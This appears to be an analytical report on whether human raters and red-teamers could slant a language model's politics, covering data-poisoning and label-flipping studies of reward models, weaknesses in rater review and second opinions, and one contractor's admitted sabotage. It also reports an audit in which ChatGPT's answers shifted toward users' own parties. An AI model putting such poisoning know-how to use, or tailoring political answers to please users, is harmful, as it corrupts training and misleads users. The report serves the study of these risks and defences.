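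Cleaning the data selectively may cost less. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of comparisons their method rated worst for safety, the reward models' safety scores rose from 92.3 to 94.2 and from 94.9 to 96.5. Nobody had tampered with those labels, so the gain came from removing ordinary errors or unhelpful examples. This would be harder to do for immigration, because the company would first have to decide which labels were politically wrong.

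### What a real rater could match

The experiments give the attacker advantages that a rater on an ordinary project would lack.

| Experiment | Control over the text | Choice of items | Hidden information needed | Competing honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2% of written answers | Full | Free | None | Probably little |
| Kusaka and colleagues, 5% of labels | None | Free | The labelled dataset | Plenty |
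| Shi and colleagues, 0.5% of labels | None | Free | The reward model's internals | Plenty |
| Wu and colleagues, 10% of pairs | Full | Free | None | Probably little |
| Hillel and colleagues, one user's votes | Indirect, through prompts | Free | None | Little or none for invented facts |

None of these experiments combines the limits of ordinary rating work, a consistent political slant, and honest raters labelling the same topic. Shi and colleagues' random reversals share some of those limits but don't favour a side. An experiment that combined all three would be fairly simple to run, and its result would be more useful here than another demonstration with hand-picked labels.

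The effect of model size is also unclear. Chen and colleagues found larger models easier to slant, and Abbas and colleagues found a stronger effect in the larger of two Llama models. But in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the larger reward model lost slightly less, and Wu and colleagues' larger model showed the planted stance less often. Today's leading chatbots are much larger than nearly all of these models, so extrapolating to them in either direction is risky.

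Later training could also weaken a slant. The researchers tested their models soon after adding the slanted data, whereas a company may train a model further before releasing it. Later training doesn't reliably remove planted behaviour, however. Abbas and colleagues cite work in which an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data produced effects that survived instruction tuning and RLHF. The effects of partisan text may be less durable, since Tam's comparison of two Llama models suggests that RLHF can keep such text out of a model's answers. Raters who vote on answers have one advantage over raters who write them, because slanted written answers usually enter before preference training and would have to survive it, while preference labels enter later.

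## What instructions and review leave to a rater or red-teamer

Researchers in these experiments could usually choose which items to change, but a rater works under written instructions, and other people may check the labels afterwards. How much room this leaves raters to act on their politics varies a great deal between companies and between questions. Some companies have told raters the right answer to a political question in advance, while others have asked only for care or balance.

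### xAI's instructions to its tutors

The most detailed political instructions that have become public come from xAI, which calls its raters AI tutors. Business Insider described the company's internal training documents in February 2025, and several writers have since summarised its story. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, two of the principles were that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. In the documents, xAI told tutors to look for "cancel culture" as well as "woke ideology". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge the chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

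*Grok AI*, a newsletter post by theprattperspective, gives more details from the same story. According to the documents, Grok should avoid topics they called "social phobias", including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user raised them. The documents gave "a hard yes" as the right answer if a user asked about racism against white people, and they treated answers in favour of diversity as possible policy violations.

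Suppose a user asks Grok whether it is possible to be racist towards white people. Answer A says yes and gives an example. Answer B says it depends on whether racism means personal prejudice or a system of power, and explains both meanings. A left-wing tutor may honestly think B is far better, but she would have to break a written rule to choose it, and any reviewer with the document could see that she had. A right-wing tutor who took the job to push Grok to the right would choose A. He isn't misreporting, because A is the correct label under the instructions. He also isn't changing anything, because a tutor with no politics would have chosen A too.

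When instructions like these settle a question, they therefore leave an activist on either side little influence over it. An activist who agrees with the company can make a difference only by going further than the rules require. For instance, if both answers say yes but one adds a paragraph on discrimination against black people, "a hard yes" doesn't settle which is better.

The more general principles leave much more room for judgment. To apply the one about false balance, a tutor has to decide whether both sides of a debate have merit. A tutor with strong views on immigration levels could sincerely believe that the other side has no case and reject an even-handed answer for that reason. A tutor with the opposite opinion could use the same principle to reject the same answer.

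Telling reviewers which topics to challenge can also produce a slant without any false labels. Suppose 100 of a model's answers overstate a left-wing case and 100 overstate a right-wing one. If reviewers are told to look hard at progressive topics, they might correct 80 of the first group and only 40 of the second. Every correction would be justified, but 20 left-wing overstatements and 60 right-wing ones would remain.

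One worker told Business Insider that the aim seemed to be "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT", and believed that the training process filtered out tutors with left-leaning views. This is one anonymous person's impression. Tutors who dislike the instructions may instead leave by choice, or do badly in training because they keep applying their own standards. If the worker was right, filtering would keep out many opponents of the company's line. It would also make reviewers more alike, so they would be less likely to object to a tutor who went further than the rules required.

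Even a company that wants a particular slant may not get it. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's summary of the results, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by July 11, 2025, particularly on government and the economy. But the answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

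The test can't separate the effect of the tutors' work from that of Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, because xAI was changing both. Still, one would expect rules against "woke ideology" to have the most effect on social issues. If xAI, which writes the rules, has trouble moving its own model in the intended direction, a single tutor would probably have more trouble.

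Snoswell notes that some developers use AI systems instead of human reviewers to apply such manuals. In those cases, an activist who disagrees with the manual has no labels to falsify.

### Apple's and OpenAI's guidance

Apple's leaked guidance is mostly about where raters should take care. Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines for people rating Apple's AI models, about 200 of whom worked in Barcelona for the contractor Transperfect. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights.

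The news site AppleInsider reports that a note on the harm of discrimination replaced the removed material. The new guidelines also changed the label for political use of the word "radical" from discriminatory to inflammatory. The new version was 125 pages long and mentioned Trump 11 times, up from three.

Politico linked the changes to Trump's election. Apple called the claim that it had shifted its policy "completely false", and Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. AppleInsider accepts that explanation and sees the edits as routine maintenance. Neither company denied the specific edits, and the published details don't show why Apple made them.

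For a rater with an agenda, the wording of the guidelines matters more than the reason for it. AppleInsider explains that contractors should pay close attention to answers on topics the guidelines mark as controversial, which need more consideration, context and evidence. This would help a reviewer reject a careless answer about vaccines, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between two careful answers about diversity policies when one opens with the benefits and the other with the drawbacks. Removing a definition of intolerance has a similar effect, because it leaves a reviewer less text to check a label against.

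Frequent revision causes trouble for honest raters too. With seventy updates a year, or about one every five days, a rater who misses an update may break a new rule by following the old one.

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out the principles the company wants ChatGPT to follow. A spokesperson told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that the Model Spec directs the model to "assume an objective point of view". By itself, that phrase would leave a rater a lot of freedom, since people on both sides of the abortion debate tend to think their own account is objective. OpenAI's contractors also receive project instructions, which may be much narrower.

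Some of those projects have no stated political purpose. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the models. In a follow-up article, Cox says that hundreds of people do this work and that their tasks include checking that answers aren't too sycophantic. A rater could apply that criterion unevenly. Suppose ChatGPT agrees with one user that immigration is too high and with another that it is too low. A rater who called only the first answer sycophantic would be using an ordinary quality rule to favour one side.

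Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a stricter standard for balance, "maximum equal approval," in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray argues that neither truthfulness nor "objectivity" is enough, because a writer can mislead people using only true facts.

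Under this definition, an answer that 70% of each side approves beats one that 90% of the left and 40% of the right approve. A company could apply it by asking, for example, 50 people from each side. An activist on the panel who dishonestly rejected the balanced answer would lower one side's approval by two percentage points. A lone rater judging balance has much more influence. But panels of 100 are expensive, and a company would have to know its raters' politics to assemble them.

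### How companies check raters

Raters are often reviewed before they start work. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes working 20 contracts for five data platforms over eight months. One large project required several quizzes before anyone could start, and the writer lost the job after missing some of them. Such quizzes can test whether raters have read the rules, but raters who disagree with the rules can pass as easily as those who agree.

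During a project, a company can mix in test items whose answers it already knows. These are a good check on someone who deliberately picks the worst answer on every subject, as one contractor told Cox they sometimes did. Test items work on political questions only if staff have decided what the right answer is. xAI's "hard yes" would make an easy test item, and so would a question about the date of an election. With two fair summaries of the abortion debate, staff would first have to choose the better one, and a rater who disagreed might be no more biased than the staff.

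Some projects require written reasons. On the television writer's first project, raters compared a chatbot's conversation with a "bible" of how the chatbot should respond, scored it from 1 to 5 and justified the score. Managers wanted the justifications copied word for word from the scoring guidelines, because original language might confuse the model. A reviewer can check whether a copied rule exists and roughly fits the answer, but learns very little about how the rater weighed that rule against others, which is where a political preference would matter.

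Reviewers may also grade the work itself. On a later project describing videos, reviewers scored each person from 1 to 5, and managers threatened to remove those with consistently low scores. Most people seemed to get about 2. Much of the feedback concerned tiny details, such as replacing "red" with "maroon", and the writer came to find the standard vague and constantly changing. The project didn't involve political content. But if reviewers elsewhere work the same way, a low score would do little to identify an activist, because so many honest people would have one.

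The same managers recruited reviewers from the annotators with the best scores, so an ideologically committed annotator who did careful work might be promoted and would then influence many other people's labels. One annotator studied every task on which she scored 1 to learn what she had done wrong. If a reviewer kept marking down balanced answers on immigration, conscientious raters like her might start to avoid such answers. But reviewers are also checked, and the company had demoted at least one to ordinary annotation.

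### What a second opinion can catch

A company can also give the same comparison to a second rater and look for disagreement. How much a disagreement reveals depends on how close the question is. Suppose, as before, that honest raters choose answer A with probability $p$, and that an activist always chooses B. An honest second rater will disagree with the activist with probability $p$, and with another honest rater with probability $2p(1-p)$. The ratio between the two is

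$$\frac{p}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

| Honest support for A | Second rater disagrees with an honest rater | Second rater disagrees with an activist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 50% | 52% | 1.04 |
| 0.70 | 42% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 18% | 90% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 95% | 10 |

If 95% of honest raters would choose A, a disagreement is ten times as likely with an activist as with an honest rater. If only 52% would, it is almost equally likely with either, so the company learns almost nothing from it. A second opinion therefore gives the least protection on close questions, which need it most because they are the easiest to reverse.

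On political topics, a reviewer can mainly check facts and clear rule violations, such as whether a bill passed or whether the model told someone how to vote. Tone and framing are harder to judge, because two accurate answers may differ only in which argument comes first or gets the most space.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, shows how a slant can survive checks for obvious breaches. The project recruited 160 American users in five states just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

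The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so a reviewer looking for explicit recommendations would have passed the other 574. Yet with memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and the slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and the slant came from personalisation, so raters weren't necessarily involved.

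A shift this small is invisible in any single answer. In a simple comparison of two unrelated sets of answers, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect, a company would need about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

answers in each set. The researchers could manage with fewer because they compared answers given to the same people.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Miller that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. This figure and the audit's finding could both be correct, because OpenAI counts responses in which bias is detectable, while the audit measured a small average shift across many responses. OpenAI's count could stay near zero even if the emphasis shifted slightly in every response.

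### Judging a worker's overall pattern

Single labels reveal little on close questions, so a company can look at all of a worker's labels together. OpenAI's contractors already use a similar approach to catch a different offence, secret use of AI. Cox obtained a document for the people who review other contractors' work for this. They may not use AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, or tell a worker why they are suspicious. Their instructions are to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue," and the clues include repetitive words and very fast work. Several contractors have lost their jobs.

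The document, as Cox describes it, doesn't deal with political slant. Applying its approach to politics would mean looking for a worker who repeatedly favours one side. Suppose a rater labels 20 comparisons about immigration, and in each, 52% of honest raters would prefer the answer less friendly to immigration. If the rater chooses the friendlier answer all 20 times, the chance of a neutral rater doing the same is $0.48^{20}$, or about one in 2.4 million. With only two comparisons, the chance would be 23%, which is too high to support a conclusion.

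An activist with only one or two labels on a topic is hard to notice but has almost no influence, and anyone with enough labels to matter has also given the company enough to examine. The company would first have to record which side each answer favours, which it might do fairly cheaply with AI judges like the two in the ChatGPT study.

Looking for patterns works less well if most raters share the activist's slant. A one-sided record is a reason for a reviewer to look more closely at the labels or have other people relabel the topic, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied.

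### What red-teamers choose

A rater judges whatever answers appear on the screen, while a red-teamer decides how to attack the model and then describes what went wrong. Some of this work is plainly political. The television writer's red-teaming tasks included persuading models to write invitations to a repeat of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, this time at the White House. Other tasks involved trying to get recipes for bombs made from household items.

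In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that its choice of red-teamers had probably affected how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. These outside experts tended to have advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI also thought its recruitment favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. It was describing sincere differences in outlook and didn't accuse anyone of distorting their findings.

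An activist could have a similar effect on purpose without writing anything false. Suppose a red-teamer makes 50 attempts to get a model to write misleading leaflets against immigration but none to get it to write misleading leaflets in favour. Her reports may all be accurate, but the company would learn only about the first failing from them and might fix only that one.

Whether this counts as misreporting depends on her instructions. If the company asked her to follow her own concerns, she has done her job, and companies often hire subject experts to do that. If the company asked her to cover both sides equally and she claimed she had, her report is false. She could also misreport by describing a trivial fault as a serious danger.

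Companies have since taken more control over what red-teamers look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad et al., 2024) describes campaigns in which the company chooses testers to suit the risks it wants to examine. It can also give them priority areas and a format for recording what they find. A tester with an ideological aim may still choose the exact prompts, but has less say over the subject.

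### From a report to a changed model

A red-teamer's report has no effect until staff act on it. Suppose the activist reports that a model wrote a leaflet blaming immigrants for most of a city's crime. Staff can first rerun the prompt. If the model refuses or gives accurate figures each time, they may treat the leaflet as a rare accident and put the report aside.

If the fault recurs, staff have to decide whether it breaks a policy, which Ahmad and colleagues call a key step after a campaign. An example may fall under an existing policy, which it may or may not violate, or it may show that the company needs a new one. The red-teamer's description matters most at this step. Staff can easily verify "the model gave false crime statistics", but "the model promotes hatred" is a judgement they would have to accept. If they accept only the first, they can correct the numbers without making the model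 refuse to write leaflets critical of immigration.

Staff then choose a remedy, such as adding the prompt to a set of tests, changing the system prompt, or commissioning new training examples. In one non-political case, after experts tested GPT-4 for chemical risks, OpenAI collected more training data to improve the model's refusal of requests for help with synthesising dangerous chemicals. The experts' findings helped set the priority, but OpenAI controlled what went into the training.

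This last stage can greatly increase the effect of a report. Wu and colleagues needed only a few hundred written refusals to change the small models they trained. If staff responded to the leaflet by writing that many, the model might also stop helping with legitimate criticism of immigration policy. Tests before release could reveal this, particularly if staff repeated each political request with the sides reversed. A model that writes a leaflet for more immigration but refuses to write one for less would fail such a test, and the company could then discard the new training data.

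Dilution therefore affects raters and red-teamers differently. Other raters' labels partly cancel a false label, but no one averages a red-teamer's report with other reports. Suppose a company receives 50 reports of roughly equal importance and has time to fix ten. A red-teamer who wrote five of them can expect the company to fix one if staff choose at random, and more if her descriptions are unusually alarming. That gives one person a lot of influence, but mostly over which problems the company considers. She could change the model's politics only if staff also accepted her reading of the problem, chose a one-sided remedy and didn't test the other side.

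## Telling deliberate misreporting from sincere political bias

Suppose a company finds that a rater has preferred the answer friendlier to immigration 20 times out of 20. The rater may be trying to change the model, or may honestly think those answers were better. To judge which is more likely, the company needs to know how much politics affects the labels of raters who aren't trying to change the model.

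### Politics in honest labels

In *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to label statements by political parties. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for the Dutch experiment, which ran in May 2022. The American experiment, which ran in January 2023, used the same design but wasn't preregistered.

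Participants read sentences on four issues and answered that the party in each sentence was in favour, against or taking no stance, or that they didn't know. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the party's name, while others saw only "X". Some read clear sentences, such as one in which Republicans call for making immigration more difficult. Others read vague ones, such as one in which Republicans say only that many immigrants are crossing the border.

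Overall, the people furthest from a party on the left–right scale did not mislabel its statements more often than others did, which they should have if politics distorted their reading. The researchers also compared people by whether they had voted for the party and whether they agreed with its position, and again found no ideological bias.

Ideology made some difference to how participants labelled the vague sentences. When "no stance" was the only answer counted as correct, Dutch participants' results varied by about ten percentage points with their distance from the party. In the United States, the difference was about five points and appeared only under a looser standard that let people infer a position. The researchers added that standard after preregistration, and their results and conclusion are inconsistent about which country supports the hypothesis. The experiment suggests that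 politics can affect labels when a text is vague, but it is poor evidence about the direction of the effect.

Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that people who knew more about politics also seemed more likely to read a position into a vague sentence, though this too varied with the country and the standard. A Dutch rater who knows that the PVV opposes immigration may label its remark about many immigrants arriving as "against". Her label is wrong under a strict instruction to judge only the sentence, but she is right about the party and is neither biased nor lying.

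*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), by contrast, reports that labelers' political identity and gender were associated with significantly different labels for both American images and Dutch text. This is compatible with the mostly negative result in *Whose truth is it anyway?* if politics affects some labeling tasks much more than others. Judging which of two answers on immigration is more helpful leaves more room for opinion than saying what a sentence states, so the mostly negative result may not carry over to preference labels.

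### Unstable raters

Companies often look for raters who contradict themselves, and removing them can greatly change the results. In the 2026 conference version of *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

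A reversal doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If six raters call a prompt harmless and five call it harmful, removing two of the six makes "harmful" the majority view. This happened often because the inconsistent raters were more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. (The paper's abstract describes 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but removing half the raters would move the overall average by only about half that difference.)

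The inconsistencies don't look planned. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In PRISM, the other dataset, someone gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. No political strategy explains these scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They attributed 57% to raters having no real opinion and 32% to raters forming opinions on the spot. Raters' ideology explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent they were, so the inconsistent raters were not a political faction.

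Filtering out inconsistent raters could even increase an activist's influence. If 20 people rate a prompt and one is an activist who always marks criticism of immigration as harmful, the activist supplies 5% of the ratings. If the company removes the ten least consistent people, the activist probably stays and supplies 10%. Only an activist who misreports occasionally, perhaps to avoid attention, risks being removed.

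Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for finding people who apply a criterion consistently but interpret it differently. One is differential item functioning analysis, which compares people who give similar ratings overall and looks for items that groups still rate differently. It could show that left-wing and right-wing raters interpret "harmful" differently in items about immigration, but it couldn't show that any of them was lying.

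### Whether raters cause a model's slant

Several studies suggest that a political slant in a finished model can have causes other than slanted raters. Tam compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained with RLHF and found that the RLHF version gave more balanced answers. Tam also tried to push both versions towards partisan text by strengthening an internal feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden. On a prompt about federal diversity programmes, the base version then produced text calling the programmes a joke, while the RLHF version still produced a neutral description.

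This is only indirect evidence about raters. If most of them had strongly favored one side in their votes, the answers would probably have leaned that way, but they didn't visibly do so. Honest raters, instructions to be balanced, or activists on both sides cancelling each other out could all have produced the same result. Tam had no data on the raters. The RLHF version had also been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters' votes.

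Tam suggests that the left-wing lean found in other studies may come from tests that force a model to agree or disagree. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which the lean remained after researchers controlled for prompt wording, and models often gave left-leaning answers even to prompts designed to evoke conservative views. These findings weaken Tam's explanation but don't refute it, because a reworded question can still force a choice.

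If the lean is real, much of it may predate the raters. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified texts used to train three open models, though they could follow every stage for only one, OLMo 3. They then measured how far the texts and the model supported positions on eight issues, including migration and social welfare, and correlated the two.

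| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Texts with a political leaning | Left-leaning texts for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Later pretraining | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Written answers | 2.6% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | 2.3% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The match was already close before the model had learned from any written answers or preference pairs. However, the 0.91 correlation is imprecise because it covers only eight issues, and its 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98. It would also stay the same if later training doubled the strength of the model's position on every issue. The later data had fewer political texts but a much stronger left-wing skew, so it may well have amplified the lean. Ceron and colleagues classified the texts, not raters' choices between them, and warn that their correlations don't establish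 causes. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which covers issues decided by the US Supreme Court, found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data.

The best reason not to automatically blame raters for a reward model's political bias comes from an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024). In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements with three reward models trained on human preferences. All three favoured the left-wing statements on average. The researchers then took facts about science and everyday life, removed the little political content they found, and trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The new models still favoured left-wing statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of model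 size and dataset.

Nobody had expressed a political preference in that second set of training data. Fulay and colleagues tested whether superficial wording could explain the result and found that it probably did for one of the four datasets, but not for the others. The models may have learned associations in pretraining between factual language and left-wing positions. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may also have made one side's more convincing. A reward model can lean left without left-wing raters, so its leaning is weak evidence about its raters' opinions and even weaker evidence that any of them lied.

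The experiment doesn't rule out raters as a source of political slant either. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models moved left after fine-tuning. The reward models trained on human preferences may have picked up some of their slant from people.

### From a pattern to an intention

One rater's labels are closer to the person than a model's answers are, but they still don't reveal a motive. Let $D$ be a rater's labels, $M$ the hypothesis that the rater is misreporting and $S$ the hypothesis of sincere bias. Bayes' rule gives

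$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid S)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(S)}.$$

If an activist gives exactly the labels a sincere partisan would, those labels are equally likely to come from either, and collecting more of the same kind doesn't change the odds that a rater is an activist. Suppose 1,000 raters include 100 sincere partisans and one activist who imitates them. A company that identifies all 101 from their one-sided labels and accuses one of them has only about a 1% chance of picking the activist.

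One-sided labels can also have causes unrelated to politics. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) found that hate speech labels changed with the screen layout and with people's first language. People also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. A rater's preference for a certain style, such as numbered lists, could also look political. In Tam's analysis, an internal feature linked to formal writing with numbered points counted as slightly Republican because the politicians' tweets that used this format were mostly Republican.

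A company would need evidence beyond the labels to tell an activist from a sincere partisan. An activist's labels contradict their own view of what the instructions require, but they normally agree with the activist's politics, so a political questionnaire wouldn't help much. The company could ask raters how much space a balanced answer should give to the weaker side of a dull dispute, such as when the school day should start, and then check whether they apply the same standard to immigration. It could also show them two answers with the same structure but the political sides reversed.

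A rater who demands equal space only when it helps her side has contradicted herself, but she may not have noticed. Sincere partisans can have double standards, and many people are inconsistent without being partisan. In PluriHarms, about 17% of people's ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. An activist's contradictions should all favour one side, which distinguishes them from random inconsistency but not from a sincere partisan's double standard.

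A company could test motive more directly by telling one randomly chosen group of raters that a batch of labels was for practice and another group that the same batch would train a model. An activist would have no reason to slant practice labels, while a sincere partisan would judge the answers the same way in both cases. The test would fail if activists slanted everything as a precaution. Honest raters might also take more care over labels that count, so the company would have to look for a greater political slant in the training labels, not just any difference between the groups.

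Responses to payment are harder to interpret. If raters earned a bonus for matching a reference answer, an activist might give up some influence for the money, but a sincere partisan might also start guessing what the company wanted. A bonus of 50 cents on each of 20 labels comes to $10, which a committed activist could easily forgo. Incentives also affect how honest people label. In another of Beck's experiments, people were less likely to correct a label supposedly produced by AI when they had to provide the right value themselves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes research on payment rules designed to make truthful labeling worthwhile, but considers such payments often impractical.

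Companies could also ask raters to explain their labels and check whether the explanations fit. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts, highlight the words that influenced them and explain how their own background affected their judgement. This took 32 minutes on average, at £9 an hour, or about £4.80 each. The questions encouraged the workers to think more slowly and led some to change their view. Asking for reasons may therefore improve honest labels, but it also changes the judgement the company is trying to measure.

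A rater who gives a poor reason for a label isn't necessarily being dishonest. In the pilot for *BiasLab*, a dataset of political news (Solaiman, 2025), some workers judged an article's slant from its topic alone, for example by treating any criticism of Trump as left-leaning. Their reasons fitted the text poorly, but nothing suggests that they were lying. A skilled activist who misreports deliberately, however, could find something true to say in favour of almost any answer.

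Several imperfect tests could still be useful together. Suppose a test catches 80% of activists and wrongly flags 10% of sincere partisans. Applied to the 101 one-sided raters above, it would flag about ten sincere partisans and probably the activist, so each flagged rater would have about a 7% chance of being the activist. If a rater were flagged by three such independent tests, that chance would rise to about 84%. The tests probably wouldn't be independent, though, because one sincere double standard could trigger all three.

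These accuracy figures are hypothetical. Arzberger and colleagues studied how people reason about labels, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency, and van der Velden and colleagues tested how people read sentences. None of these studies included raters known to be misreporting, so they can't show how well any sign would identify a misreporter. Researchers could find out by secretly asking some paid raters to slant their labels and then testing whether reviewers could tell them from sincere partisans.

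### Whether the motive matters

The company arguably doesn't need to know whether a rater is lying or sincerely biased. Training uses only the questions, answers and labels, so identical datasets produce the same model whether or not the labels are honest. Some defences against false labels therefore assume only that a certain fraction of the labels is wrong.

This argument is correct for a dataset that already exists. But a company also has to decide whom to hire, how to weight their labels and what to tell them next time, and sincere and strategic raters respond differently to those decisions.

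A politically balanced pool of raters is the obvious remedy for sincere bias. If 90% of left-wing raters and 60% of right-wing raters honestly consider answer A more balanced, a pool with equal numbers of each would choose A 75% of the time. Some right-wing raters might instead always choose B because it helps their cause.

| Right-wing raters who always choose B | Right-wing raters' choices of A | Balanced pool's choices of A |
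|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% |
| One in ten | 54% | 72% |
| All | 0% | 45% |

In the last row, B wins even though the pool is politically balanced and most people on both sides honestly think A is better. The same would happen with the sides reversed. If left-wing raters responded by always choosing A, the pool would split evenly and the company could no longer tell that A was better. However, more than five in six right-wing raters would have to misreport to reverse the result, so this is a problem of mass exaggeration. Balancing the pool doesn't stop a lone activist or make one much more dangerous.

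Weighting can give a lone activist more influence. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* discusses adjusting labels according to labelers' identity, weighting them to match the target population, and modelling differences between groups. Suppose a company has 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing raters and weights the two groups equally. Each right-wing rater then counts for about 2.3 times as much as each left-wing one. A left-wing activist who claimed to be right-wing would get more than twice the influence and would also distort the company's picture of right-wing opinion. These methods depend on raters describing themselves honestly, and sincere partisans have no particular reason to lie.

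Clearer instructions should help with sincere raters, who want to follow them, but an activist could use the same instructions to work out which slanted labels would be hardest to challenge. The threat of dismissal may deter an activist, but it can't make a sincere partisan see an answer differently.

Dismissing raters may also be unfair. Coyne argues that treating raters as legitimate stakeholders makes little sense if they are then removed for disagreeing with one another or with the designers. If the company hired people to represent the public, a sincere partisan is doing the job, but someone who conceals their real judgement isn't. Confusing the two could also create a new slant. If the 1,000 raters were evenly split between left and right, and the company dismissed all 101 left-wing raters with one-sided records, it would remove one activist and 100 honest people, and the left's share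 of the pool would fall from 50% to 44%.

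## Known cases of raters and insiders acting on their views

In September 2026 a contractor admitted to Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, that they had sometimes given false labels on purpose. Such an admission is useful evidence because a company can rarely prove that a rater lied. No other account comes as close to deliberate ideological misreporting by a paid rater, though the contractor wanted to damage AI, not to spread an ideology.

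### A contractor who chose the worst answers

The contractor, who spoke anonymously, had helped train models for various AI companies. "I did feel guilty about doing this kind of work at the start," they said. They said they sometimes ignored the answers and chose at random, and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but they told Cox it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

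Random clicking may be only carelessness, but choosing the worst answer is clearly deliberate misreporting. It is also harder to explain as laziness, because the contractor had to read all the answers to find the worst one, which takes as long as honest work and pays no better.

In published remarks, the contractor doesn't name the companies or say how long this went on, how many labels were false, or whether any reviewer noticed. Nobody has published a comparison of those labels with other people's, so the account rests on the contractor's word, and someone who mislabeled mostly out of boredom might prefer to describe it as sabotage.

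The contractor's doubts about the effect seem reasonable. Suppose 300 equally active raters label similar comparisons, and honest raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. One rater who always chooses the worse answer lowers the recorded rate to 89.7%. One who clicks at random lowers it to about 89.9%. If random clickers supply a share $s$ of the labels and honest raters choose the better answer with probability $p$, the recorded rate is

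$$q = (1-s)\,p + \frac{s}{2},$$

which stays above one half whenever $p$ does, unless nobody honest is left. Random clicking can therefore blur a majority but can't be expected to reverse it. On a project with five raters instead of 300, always choosing the worse answer would lower the rate from 90% to 72%, which is a lot more serious.

The contractor didn't explain the guilt. It may have come from a moral objection to AI, in which case this is a rater acting on an ethical view. But nothing in the account suggests that the contractor wanted to move models to the left or right, and bad labels on every subject wouldn't do that.

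### Dismissals for using AI

Cox was mainly reporting on a more common offence, in which contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models secretly had AI do the work. One contractor said that people lose their jobs over this "all the time" and that it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Many contractors post pieces of work in Slack advice channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

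Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and had found no joy in the job. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

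Contractors talk about dismissals for AI use and not about dismissals for politics. This is only weak evidence that slanted labels are rare, because reviewers can detect AI use more easily. AI-written feedback often has clues such as repetitive wording, while a false preference label looks the same as an honest one.

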